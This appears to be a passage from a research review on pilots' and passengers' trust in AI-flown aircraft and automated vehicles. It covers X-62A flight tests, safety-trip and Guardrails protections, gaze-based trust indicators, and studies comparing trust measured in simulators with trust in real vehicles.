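But the evaluation pilot experiences the agent's decisions as the safety pilot carries them out. The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials adjusted their controls between about 10 and 50 times a second, which no human can copy. The safety pilot would smooth out rapid corrections and add a short delay, so a pilot who came to trust the agent in an L-29 might find its flying strange in an aircraft it controlled directly. The L-29 is also much slower than an F-16, so the pilot has more time to notice a mistake.

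The safety pilot's presence may affect trust even more. An evaluation pilot who dislikes what the agent is doing can still leave it engaged, believing that a colleague in the front seat will prevent a crash. If the safety pilot would stop nine in ten of the failures that could destroy the aircraft, the danger from those failures falls to a tenth, and the evaluation pilot can reasonably accept a less reliable agent. Takeover counts from such a flight would underestimate how often pilots would intervene without a safety pilot.

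Participants may also guess that a human is flying, or sometimes forget that a machine is supposed to be. Their answers would then partly reflect their trust in another pilot. This is less of a problem if they believe that an AI makes the decisions and a person only carries them out, as in the arrangement Aerospace Testing International describes. Researchers can check by asking participants after the flight who or what they thought was in control.

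### Nine pilots and three indicators of trust

Highland and colleagues tested in live flight whether they could measure a pilot's trust during a dogfight without stopping to ask. The Test Pilot School funded the study and supplied the nine evaluation pilots. Over nine scenarios, the researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, workload and performance on their mission-management task.

The researchers computed three possible indicators of trust from these recordings: disengagements, real-time workload and the cross-check ratio. Pilots use "cross-check" to mean looking regularly from one source of information to another. In Javorsek's description of the measurements, the ratio is the time a pilot spends looking out of the window, which counted as checking the agent's flying, divided by the time spent on the battle task. A pilot who looks outside for 15 seconds and works on the battle for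 45 has a ratio of 15/45, or 0.33. A lower ratio suggests more trust, because the pilot feels less need to check.

Scielzo and Lin describe some independent support for using gaze in this way, a preliminary model by Gibbs and colleagues (2024) that classified trust from the gaze of people directing simulated rescue drones, using the ratings they gave during the task. But a fighter pilot also looks outside for other reasons, such as to watch the enemy or to see the horizon, which helps with orientation and airsickness. In flight, a pilot can also check on the agent by feeling hard turns, which isn't possible in a fixed simulator. The same pilot might therefore look outside less in flight while monitoring the agent just as closely. Strong g-forces could also reduce the ratio by making it hard to turn the head.

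Highland and colleagues report that conventional trust questionnaires supported the three indicators, which is useful evidence that the recordings reflect something the pilots would call trust. But the sample was only nine people, so a correlation between an indicator and a questionnaire has to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and a study of this size can confirm only strong relationships. Flying more scenarios gives a better picture of each pilot but does not make the sample larger. Test pilots are also trained to look for faults in aircraft, so they may check an agent more than a squadron pilot would.

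Using the indicators together removes some of the ambiguity of counting takeovers alone. The table gives possible explanations for several combinations.

| Takeovers | Cross-check ratio | Workload | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Low | Moderate | Calibrated trust in a good agent, or overtrust in a poor one |
| Few | Low | High | Trust, or no attention left for checking |
| Few | High | Moderate | Distrust that has not yet led to a takeover, or interest in the enemy |
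| Many | High | Moderate | Undertrust of a good agent, or calibrated trust in a poor one |

Workload helps distinguish trust from overload, and gaze helps distinguish a watchful pilot from an inattentive one. But the first and last rows each include both a calibrated pilot and a badly calibrated one, and more measurements of the pilot would not tell them apart without evidence of how well the agent flew. Highland and colleagues left that distinction to future work, so their study measured signs of trust in flight but not whether that trust was calibrated.

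The rest of the programme's trust work was at the same stage. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that the first phase had measured and modelled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and from physiological data. The next step was to compare that trust with what the dogfighting algorithms could do.

### How often a pilot should look

A cross-check ratio is too high or too low only in comparison with how much checking the situation requires. A simple calculation gives a standard. Let c be the cost of one look at the agent, in attention taken from the battle. Let λ be the average number of faults per second, and d the cost of each second that a fault goes unnoticed. If the pilot looks every T seconds, a fault will on average wait half that time, T/2, before the pilot sees it. The total cost per second is:

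c/T + λ × d × T/2

Frequent looks make the first term large, and rare looks make the second term large. The sum is smallest when:

T = √(2c / (λ × d))

Suppose an agent has one fault every 600 seconds in the simulator, and each second that a fault goes unnoticed is 12 times as bad as making one check. The pilot should then check every 10 seconds. If faults are four times as frequent in a real aircraft, the pilot should check every 5 seconds. A pilot who keeps the simulator habit will check half as often as necessary. If each check takes one second, the share of time spent checking should rise from 10% to 20%.

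Greater danger, like lower reliability, means the pilot should check the agent more often. If faults are no more frequent but each does four times as much harm because the aircraft is real, the pilot should again look every 5 seconds. So a pilot whose cross-check ratio doubles between the simulator and the aircraft may trust the agent as much as before and be right to check it more. Comparing the ratios alone would wrongly suggest a loss of trust.

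The calculation assumes that every look reveals any fault and that conditions stay constant, but conditions change during a dogfight. In the master's thesis *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to identify which phases of a fight raise or lower the human's workload while an AI pilot flies. The factors include the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the number of tasks the pilot has and the information on the displays. Thompson studied them because a pilot can take on other tasks only when flying with the agent leaves enough mental capacity.

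The phases of a dogfight matter for trust because they change how much a pilot needs to check the AI and how much capacity the pilot has to do so. When two aircraft are closing on each other, a fault might do 25 times as much harm per second as when they are far apart. The best interval between checks in the example would then drop from 10 seconds to 2. A pilot who checked every 5 seconds throughout would check too often in the quiet phase and too rarely in the dangerous one, though the average over the fight could still seem reasonable. Workload also varies with the phase, so readings are easier to interpret when researchers compare pilots at the same distance and position, with the same number of tasks.

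### Guiding the pilot's attention

After measuring attention, Smith and Schnell tested an attention calibration system, which aims to improve how the pilot divides attention between the agent and other tasks without adding to the workload. Participants flew through live combat manoeuvres with agents "simulated to be in control" and did non-flying tasks from the combat scenario, both with and without the system. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. ACE paid for part of the research.

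With the system on, pilots performed better on their tasks, reported or showed more trust, and had a lower workload. These results are encouraging, because a system like this can easily become one more thing for pilots to attend to. They are also consistent with the system sparing pilots unnecessary checks.

However, pilots who stopped monitoring the agent would produce much the same results, because they would also have more time for the battle and less to do, and their behaviour would look like trust. The difference would appear only when the agent made a mistake, which a pilot with well-guided attention would notice sooner than before, while one who had stopped monitoring would notice it later or not at all. Practice could also explain some of the results if pilots tended to fly with the system after they had already flown without it.

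The extra trust was an improvement only if it brought pilots' estimates closer to the agent's actual performance. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a pilot's estimate rises from 70% to 85%, the error shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. If the agent succeeds only 75% of the time and the estimate rises from 80% to 90%, the error grows from 5 points to 15. Both changes would raise average trust, and Smith and Schnell's result does not distinguish between them because it concerns only the level of trust.

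It is also unclear whether the pilots trusted the agent more or only expected the attention system to warn them in time. A pilot who expects a warning can sensibly rely more on the agent as long as the warnings work. But if the attention system fails at the same moment as the agent, perhaps because both use the same faulty sensor, the pilot has less protection than before.

An experiment could test calibration directly by adding planned mistakes. The safety pilot would fly sound manoeuvres on some runs and a late or dangerous turn on others. The attention system would be on for half of the sound runs and half of the faulty ones. If the system improves calibration, pilots should trust the agent more on the sound runs and less on the faulty ones, and take over sooner when a mistake begins. Afterwards, researchers could replay a video of the flight and stop it at each look or takeover to ask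 the pilot the reason, which would help separate distrust from curiosity, discomfort and habit. The L-29 arrangement suits this experiment because the safety pilot can repeat the same mistake for every participant and correct it before it becomes dangerous.

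## Flight tests with AI at the controls

In the L-29 experiments, a human carried out the agent's commands, whereas an agent can directly fly the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other types of aircraft. The X-62A's flights show how an agent's behaviour can change outside the simulator, but much less is public about how far the pilots aboard trusted the agent.

### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

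ACE agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA names four developers: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had hosted the 2020 contest. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* puts the tests at 17 hours, presumably of flying time, since DARPA says they took several days. AFRL says engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes.

According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's engineers tested their agent in a detailed simulation, then connected it to real aircraft hardware, and only then let it fly under supervision. They expected it to shoot down its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive, and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive.

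In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 over a couple of weeks. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The aircraft then flew at each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, and a safety pilot would have had almost no time to notice and correct a mistake.

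Much of the protection therefore had to come from limits set in advance. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The winner of the 2020 contest sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent, a tactic the separation limit would have ruled out.

Kohler counts 21 test flights in less than a year and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The magazine Aerospace America reports that engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air.

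Shield AI gives the most specific public example of a difference between simulation and flight. Pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested a rule that tied the agent's closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety, but gives no figures. The example shows why a high simulated kill rate is not enough, since an agent can achieve one while approaching in a way that makes a real attack hard to control.

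### What the public results leave out

Officials said the agents "performed well in general" but withheld their win rates, citing national security. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* quotes Ryan Hefron, then ACE's manager, as saying asking who won doesn't capture the nuance of the testing. That may be fair to the engineers, who were mainly trying to show that such software could fly safely. But without a success rate, nobody outside the programme can judge whether a pilot's trust in the agent was too high or too low.

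DARPA could publish evidence of calibration without revealing the win rate. For example, if pilots predicted that an agent would win 70% of its fights and it won 60%, DARPA could report only that they overestimated it by 10 percentage points. DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for 2023, but no results from them appear to be public.

Officials did release the takeover record. The lack of takeovers in the dogfights is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 test flights without a takeover, the clean-record bound on its rate of takeover-free flights would be only 87%. If four developers' agents had split the flights equally, each would have flown about five, with a bound of about 55%. Frequent software changes weaken the evidence further, because some flights tested earlier versions.

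Hefron, who flew in the X-62A, told reporters that the experience "wasn't terribly different" from flying with a student pilot, since an instructor doesn't always know what a student is thinking. An instructor who watches closely and is ready to take over can be comfortable without trusting the student much.

### How a safety trip works

Run-time assurance is separate, simpler software that watches an agent and overrides it before the agent breaks a safety limit. Engineers can check this software more easily than they can check a neural network. That matters because there was no established way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, as James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense.

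The X-62A's version dates from the 1990s, long before anyone put an AI agent in the aircraft. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, describes what happens in a "safety trip":

1. The system monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft's flight.
2. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software.
3. It stabilises the aircraft.
4. It transfers control to the human safety pilot.

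Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that trips are "disconcerting" but protect the aircraft "very, very well". "You have to almost take a breath for a second," he said, because things still seem to be going wrong before they slowly improve.

A trip takes all control away from the agent at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method, called Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's or agent's command with a safe one. Guardrails repeats these steps throughout the flight:

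1. It predicts the aircraft's path if a backup manoeuvre began now. In these tests, the manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.
2. It finds the smallest safety margin, h, along that path. For an altitude limit, this is the distance in feet between the path and the limit.
3. It converts the margin into a weight, λ, which is 1 when no margin remains and close to 0 when the margin is large.
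4. It adds the two commands together in proportion to that weight.

For margins of zero or more, the formulas are:

λ = e^(−βh)

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The constant β sets how close to the limit the aircraft must be before the system intervenes strongly. Suppose β is 0.005 per foot, and a pilot near an altitude ceiling pulls up at 3 g while the backup manoeuvre calls for 1 g. With a margin of 500 feet, λ is 0.08 and the command is 2.8 g, so the pilot would hardly notice. At 100 feet, λ is 0.61 and the command is 1.8 g. With no margin left, the backup manoeuvre has full control.

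Singletary and colleagues flew 14 tests over five flights of the X-62A in September 2024. They set limits on g-forces, altitude and position, and pilots deliberately tried to break them. Guardrail software enforced the limits each time, except that g-forces briefly exceeded their limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands. The mathematical guarantee of safety applies to a simplified aircraft with no wind, so the guardrail software, too, relies on a model that differs from reality.

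A human pilot supplied the commands in all 14 tests. The tests are good evidence that Guardrails can restrain a determined person, but an AI agent might approach the limits in ways that no pilot would try.

### Trust in the agent or in its protection

Gray described the agents as "completely unproven robots" but said that every flight test had been low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. Both can be true because the safety trips were there to keep the agents from crashing the aircraft. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing*, the Air Force Test Center credits the X-62A with 30 years of demonstrated safety protections. The agents' software could be one night old, so a pilot whose trust was well calibrated would have trusted the protections more than the agents.

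Like the safety pilot in the L-29, a protective layer lowers the cost of an agent's failures, so a pilot may take over less often without trusting the agent more. In the earlier cost calculation, cutting the average cost of a failure from 100 units to 40 lowered the threshold for taking over from 90% to 75%.

The same reasoning applies to people's willingness to fly in the aircraft. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during a mock dogfight. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. Johns Hopkins APL presents the flight as a sign of growing trust in autonomy. But Kendall was relying on the agent, the safety trips and the safety pilot together, so his decision to fly does not show how much he trusted each one.

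The agent and the safety trips need to be considered separately, even though the pilot always flies with both, because they do different jobs. A safety trip can stop an agent from hitting the ground, but not from choosing a poor attack or losing the fight within the limits. A pilot who feels safe because of the trips may therefore pay too little attention to the agent's tactics.

The protections may also differ in combat or on another aircraft. Training limits such as 1,000 feet of separation might have to be dropped in combat. DARPA and the Air Force have since modified F-16s under a programme called VENOM, and DARPA describes these aircraft as safe for experiments because a pilot can switch between human and AI control. A pilot moving from the X-62A to one of them would need to know which of the X-62A's protections it still had.

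The more smoothly a protective layer intervenes, the harder it may be for a pilot to learn how good the agent is. After a safety trip, the pilot knows that the aircraft was approaching a limit, but Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails so that pilots would feel no abrupt changes. If it corrected an agent's dive ten times in a flight without the pilot noticing, the pilot might credit the agent with ten good recoveries. A display of λ would help, as would a record of what the agent had commanded before each correction.

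Nobody appears to have published separate measurements of X-62A pilots' trust in the agent and in its protection. Researchers could ask pilots to rate their trust in each, and to say when they would take over if the safety trips were switched off. They could test the second answer safely in a simulator.

### Two hundred hours in a light aircraft

The Canadian flights that Wang and colleagues reviewed offer more detail about how supervising pilots behave. The company Ribbit had automated a two-seat Challenger 2 light aircraft so that it could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. The team collected about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023, and the study covers two test pilots and three engineers.

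During take-off and landing, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the automation. The pilot's hands were more relaxed in cruise and during taxi. A sudden nose-down movement just after take-off raised pilots' stress and distrust even when it was safe. Trust grew slowly in cruise, where the automation always held its path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a more comfortable ride.

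A pilot whose hand hovers over the switch may still trust the automation. Near the ground, the pilot might have only three seconds to correct a fault, and reaching for the switch could take one of them. The same fault at cruising height might allow half a minute. Wang and colleagues likewise explain the change mainly by a rise in the trust that pilots required, rather than a fall in the trust they had.

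Pilots also sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to safety. As its engineers intended, the automation accelerated and braked more gently on the ground than a human would, and an impatient pilot might find it too slow and prefer to taxi by hand.

Some flights measured how the aircraft responded to its controls, which required rocking it back and forth faster and faster. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the automation was, although they knew the automation could control the movements more finely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pilots' sense of control and the stress of the roller-coaster-like motion explain the difference. A pilot at the controls also knows what is about to happen and can stop at once.

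Knowing that the machine was better did not make these pilots equally willing to rely on it. A simulator without motion would probably not reveal the problem, because the pilot would see the movements but not feel them. The team flew every test in simulation first, but the study includes no trust ratings from those sessions to compare with the ratings from the flights.

The trust ratings it does include have a serious weakness. They were based partly on the behaviour they were used to explain, so some agreement between the two was guaranteed. Nobody recorded trust during the flights. The pilots and engineers later watched cockpit videos alongside flight data, and estimated how much they had trusted the automation and how much trust they had required. They based these estimates partly on the timing of disengagements and "precautionary body language". For example, a pilot who saw a hand over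 the switch could infer that trust had been close to the required level, and the model would then use that estimate to explain why the hand was there.

The recorded behaviour is stronger evidence than the trust curves, but it comes from two pilots. Most of the research team also worked for Ribbit, which had an interest in the system's success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the flights to study trust, and they plan other flights for that purpose.

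### Heart rates and rough rides

*Physiological and Subjective Responses of Pilots during Advanced Air Mobility Flight Testing* (Monk, Fettrow and colleagues, 2024) describes tests over Connecticut with two Sikorsky helicopters, during which NASA collected measurements in flight. One helicopter flew a conflicting path as the intruder. In the other, a research pilot either avoided it by hand, approved an automated manoeuvre or watched the automation act without needing approval. A safety pilot sat beside the research pilot.

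The data cover 64 encounters, including 10 that required no action. After each one, the pilot rated workload and the roughness of the ride from 1 to 10. The researchers also recorded heart rate, eye movements and oxygen levels in the front of the brain.

Workload averaged 4.5 and did not differ significantly between manual and automated encounters. Pilots rated the ride rougher when the automation manoeuvred without pilot approval (5.8) than in manual flying (4.0). Heart rate rose by about 5 beats per minute during rough encounters and fell slightly during smooth ones, but did not depend on whether a human or the automation was flying.

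The difference in roughness may not be due to the automation. In all 12 encounters where it acted without asking, a collision was close enough to require an immediate response, whereas some of the 18 manual encounters allowed up to 55 seconds to respond. An urgent manoeuvre is likely to feel rougher whoever flies it. Having the pilot and the automation each fly the same manoeuvre at the same distance would show whether the automation itself makes the flight rougher.

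Monk and colleagues did not ask pilots how much they trusted the automation, but their study helps with interpreting indirect measures of trust. Pilots looked out of the window more when the aircraft banked more steeply, probably to keep their sense of direction, so a high cross-check ratio does not necessarily mean that they distrust the agent.

The sensors also worked less well than in the simulator. Vibration and changing light reduced the quality of the eye-tracking data, and only 23 encounters produced usable recordings. One pilot could not wear the tracker with prescription glasses. Another put the tracker's recording unit in a pocket, where it shut down, possibly from overheating. The 64 encounters came from only a couple of pilots, so the statistical tests are weak evidence about pilots in general.

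### AI-flown combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

AI has since flown more kinds of missions and fighters. The announcements describe what the agents did, but no measurements of pilots' trust appear to be public for the tests below.

By February 2026, AI agents that evade missiles had been tested on the X-62A. According to Aerospace America, the best agents moved through increasingly realistic simulations. Test pilot students then watched from a simulator cockpit as the agents performed the manoeuvres planned for the aircraft. After that, at least five agents took part in about half a dozen live flights. These tests would have been a convenient setting for measuring the same pilots' trust in the same manoeuvres before and during flight.

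Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* explains that in earlier tests people locked onto the target while the AI flew, but in the April 2026 intercepts the AI did both. D'Urso's (2026) *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* identifies the sensor as Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which tracks targets by their heat. The pilot now has to judge whether the agent has found the right aircraft as well as whether it is flying well, because it could fly well and still intercept the wrong target.

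A second set of X-62A flights that month tested an agent from an outside developer, along with stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set, according to Kohler. By July, an agent had also flown one of the VENOM F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents together. They are standard F-16s with an added kit, so they could give more pilots experience with AI than a single X-62A can.

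In Sweden, Saab and the German company Helsing tested an agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter. Saab (2025) reports that Centaur took control of the aircraft during three flights, the first on 28 May 2025. The agent manoeuvred against an opponent beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) identifies the opponent as a crewed Gripen D.

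Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports instead that the first two flights used a simulator and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. Helsing (2025) agrees with Saab that the aircraft gave Centaur control, and the companies' account is probably more reliable on this point. The difference would matter to a study of trust, because a pilot who carries out each command can refuse it, while one who has handed over control must notice a bad manoeuvre and interrupt it. In either case, the pilot decided whether to fire, so nobody had to trust Centaur with that decision.

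The pilot supervising a collaborative combat aircraft sits in another aircraft. In a 2024 test, a battle manager in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which stood in for drones and fought two mock enemies. The War Zone's report on the test also quotes Michael Atwood of the drone maker General Atomics, who had tried directing drones from a tablet in a jet and said "it was really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about the drone. An F-22 pilot has since directed a YFQ-44A, a purpose-built drone.

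Measures from the X-62A don't transfer easily to this arrangement. Time per disengagement assumes that the pilot can take the controls, but a pilot directing a drone may only be able to change its orders. Reliance then means giving the drone a task without checking how the drone carries it out. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that commanding more aircraft, and more sophisticated ones, may place growing mental demands on the human, and that others may come to see the human as a bottleneck in fast combat. Pilots under that pressure might check the drones less often even if they didn't trust them more.

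The planned fleet is also much larger than anything yet tested. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refers to plans for more than 1,000 such aircraft. It also notes that the X-62A's tests had not included real sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative opponents. The 2026 intercepts addressed the lack of real sensors. Uncooperative opponents are harder to arrange, because a test aircraft has to follow safety rules that an enemy would ignore.

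In a large fleet, a pilot's own experience may be a poor guide to reliability. Suppose that 1,000 drones each fly once a day and that the agent makes a serious error on one flight in 2,000. The fleet would average one error every two days, but a pilot who directed four drones a day would see one only about every 500 days and would have to learn about most failures from other people.

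## Studies that compare trust in simulation and in reality

Flight tests show how pilots treat automation in the air, but trust must also be measured in a simulator to tell whether it changes between the two. A limited search found no published study that did both with the same pilots and the same automation. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people followed robots out of buildings, rode in self-driving cars or watched videos of drones.

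### What a clean comparison needs

A clean comparison changes whether the situation is real and keeps everything else the same:

- The same people take part in both settings, since some people trust machines much more than others do.
- They do the same task, with the same competing work and the same way to take over.
- The system behaves the same way, including its mistakes.
- The researchers measure trust with the same question or behaviour, at the same moments.

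Half the participants should start in the simulator and half in the real vehicle. Suppose practice raises trust by one point on a ten-point scale and real danger lowers it by one point. If everyone starts in the simulator, the two effects cancel out and the researchers see no difference in trust between the simulator and the real vehicle.

Keeping the system's behaviour constant is especially hard with aircraft. If an agent flies worse in a real jet than in the simulator, a fall in the pilot's trust may be good calibration rather than a reaction to danger.

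*How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience* (Hock, Kraus and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes absolute validity, how close simulator results come to real ones, from relative validity, whether they change in the same direction. If pilots rate their trust in a good agent 8 and in a poor one 5 in the simulator, then 7 and 4 in flight, the simulator has relative validity, and engineers could use it to choose between the agents. But it overestimates trust in both, so they could not use it to predict how much pilots will trust either one in the air.

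Hock and colleagues also discuss the common criticism that simulator studies of dangerous situations show what people can do but not what they choose to do. This matters for reliance because taking over is a choice. They observed that trust rose again very quickly after a failure in a simulator, whereas a driver whose real car fails may worry about it for a long time. If pilots are similar, simulator studies would underestimate how long they avoid an agent that has frightened them.

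### Following a robot through smoke

The sharpest contrast with simulation comes from an experiment with a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people followed a robot to a room and then chose whether to follow it again in an apparent emergency. All 26 did, although half of them had just seen it guide people badly.

In the experiment described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Its mistakes included leading people into the wrong room and circling twice. In the conference room, participants filled in a survey and read a magazine article while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back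 of the building. They could instead have left the way they had come in, which had exit signs.

All 13 people who had seen the robot perform badly still followed it in the emergency. By the clean-record bound, this supports a true rate of at least 79% among similar people in the same situation. The study and some smaller follow-ups had 42 participants in total. Participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave the way they had come in.

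In earlier simulation studies without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The greater trust found in a realistic emergency has several possible explanations besides the realism itself.

The researchers suggest that people saw the robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it under time pressure. Authority might matter less to a pilot, who commands the aircraft and knows how to fly it, but time pressure could matter a great deal, because a pilot in a dogfight may have no time to consider the agent's past performance before deciding whether to take over.

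Participants may also not have believed that they were in danger. Someone who suspects that a university has staged a fire loses nothing by following the robot to see what happens. If participants felt safe, the experiment shows little about trust, because trust requires the possibility of harm, and the same people might have run for the marked exit in a real fire. The researchers had also asked them to follow the robot at the start, and some may have assumed that the instruction still applied.

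Comparing the staged fire with the earlier simulations cannot settle this, because they differed in much more than the realism of the danger. The staged fire had a physical robot, real corridors and researchers nearby, and the participants and the robot's mistakes may also have differed. The task could be different too. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, an earlier virtual study by Robinette and Howard, fifteen volunteers each completed seven scenarios in a three-dimensional computer environment, one without a robot. A person who goes through several simulated emergencies in a row may treat them as puzzles.

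Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, summarises later work that used simulation, virtual reality and physical experiments, and concludes that people tend to overtrust robots. The summary gives no figures to show whether this tendency is stronger in physical experiments. A better-controlled test would have the same robot make the same mistake in a real corridor and in a virtual copy of it, with the same alarm and time to decide.

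### The same software in a car and a simulator

Morgan, Williams and colleagues (2018) came much closer to a clean comparison in *Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers*. They recruited 46 drivers aged 22 to 78 to ride in a self-driving road vehicle called the Wildcat and in a simulator that did not move. The same decision-making software controlled both, and half the participants started with the simulator.

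Each ride followed a roughly ten-minute route around a university campus up to three times, at no more than 20 miles per hour. The route included seven kinds of turn at T-junctions, some with other traffic. After each turn, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10. A safety driver sat in the Wildcat, and participants could trigger an emergency stop.

The researchers expected higher trust in the simulator because it was a fixed platform. Average trust was almost the same, at 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 on the road. But when the vehicle turned left out of a side road, the 37 people in the direct comparison trusted the simulator more. The gap, calculated from the reported statistics, was about 0.8 points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.1. Trust did not differ significantly for right turns, and a similar calculation suggests that a gap of much more than half a point is unlikely.

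Nausea may have affected the comparison. In the simulator, 11% of participants had dropped out after one circuit and 24% after three, while one person left the road trial because they felt uncomfortable. Dropouts like these can make trust look more similar in the two settings, because the results leave out the people most bothered by either one.

Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, used the Wildcat and a similar simulator to study encounters with cyclists and pedestrians. They recruited 134 people, of whom 76 completed enough of both trials for a direct comparison. The table gives the average trust of those 76 people on a scale from 0 to 10.

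| What the vehicle did | On the road | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Drove over an empty pedestrian crossing | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Stopped for a pedestrian at the crossing | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Overtook a parked car | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Let a cyclist pass before overtaking | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Turned right into an empty side road | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Let a pedestrian cross before turning right | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Let a cyclist pass before turning right | 8.2 | 8.2 |

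Trust differed significantly only at the empty crossing and during overtaking with a cyclist present, and in both cases it was higher on the road. Parkin and colleagues attribute the difference at the empty crossing to the way the simulator started. The crossing always came first, just after a burst of acceleration and noise that seemed to surprise people. Excluding that crossing, average trust was about 8.1 on the road and 8.0 in the simulator.

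The averages matched, but the simulator did not reproduce how trust changed from one situation to another. On the road, trust was half a point higher when the vehicle let a cyclist pass before overtaking than when the road was clear, while in the simulator it was the same in both cases. Parkin and colleagues point out that a simulator-only study would have missed this effect. They suggest that seeing the vehicle give way reassured people.

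These differences can matter more to a pilot than the average does, because they affect the resolution of trust. A simulator could predict average trust correctly and still be wrong about which manoeuvres will worry pilots in flight.

Some participants also judged the vehicle from a different position on the road. Everyone sat inside it in the simulator, but in the road trials the cyclists and pedestrians watched from the pavement, for safety and insurance reasons, so they were judging a vehicle that was not carrying them. Parkin and colleagues found no significant sign that this affected the comparison, since the difference between road and simulator was similar for cyclists, pedestrians and drivers. But each group was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

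The rating scale raises another problem. In the simulator, Morgan and colleagues asked people how much they trusted "the automated vehicle simulator". A person might answer 8 there because the program seems to follow the rules of the road, and 8 in the Wildcat because they feel safe inside it, so the ratings would match but describe different things. Researchers could instead ask how many of the next 100 turns the vehicle would complete safely. The answers would mean the same thing in both places, and researchers could check them against the vehicle's record.

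### Similar ratings but different gaze

People may also report the same trust in both settings but behave differently. Strauch, Mühl and colleagues (2019), in *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective*, ran one experiment in real traffic and another in a simulator. In both, passengers rode with the automation in control and with a human driver, though in the simulator they only believed that a human was driving. The researchers recorded trust ratings and how often passengers looked at places that mattered for safety, such as the road and the steering wheel.

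Passengers rated their trust similarly on questionnaires in the simulator and the real car, but their gaze differed. In the real car, they looked at these places more when the automation was driving than when the human was. In the simulator, there was no such difference.

The result fits the earlier calculation in which greater danger justified more frequent checks even when trust had not changed. But the real road was also more interesting to look at, and the car may have driven differently from the human. Strauch and colleagues varied driving style in the simulator and found that it affected trust ratings. They report in the highlights that it also affected gaze, but in the abstract that it did not do so in the simulator. They also found a weaker link between gaze and trust than recent studies of drivers had found. Passengers do not need to watch the road, so gaze may be a better sign of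 trust when the people studied are pilots who have to be ready to take over.

### Professional test drivers

Pilots who evaluate AI agents are more like professional test drivers than like members of the public. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development*, Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025) asked 22 professional drivers to judge two lane-keeping systems. One steers only when the car is about to leave the lane, and the other steers continuously to keep it in the middle.

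The researchers tried to make the systems behave the same way in both settings. They ran the real car's control code in a moving simulator, and before collecting opinions, they compared measurements such as when the system stepped in, how hard it steered and how far the car drifted. The drivers tested both systems on a straight track at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour, with their hands on and off the wheel. They repeated each manoeuvre five times before rating it, and did the same in the simulator.

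The professionals' ratings in the simulator and in reality were similar for interaction with the driver, perceived safety and how well the systems worked. They differed significantly on two of the more detailed measures, which were how strongly the first system intervened and how consistently the second behaved. This is good evidence that professionals can judge many qualities of an automated controller in a simulator, provided that engineers have first checked that the simulated controller behaves like the real one.

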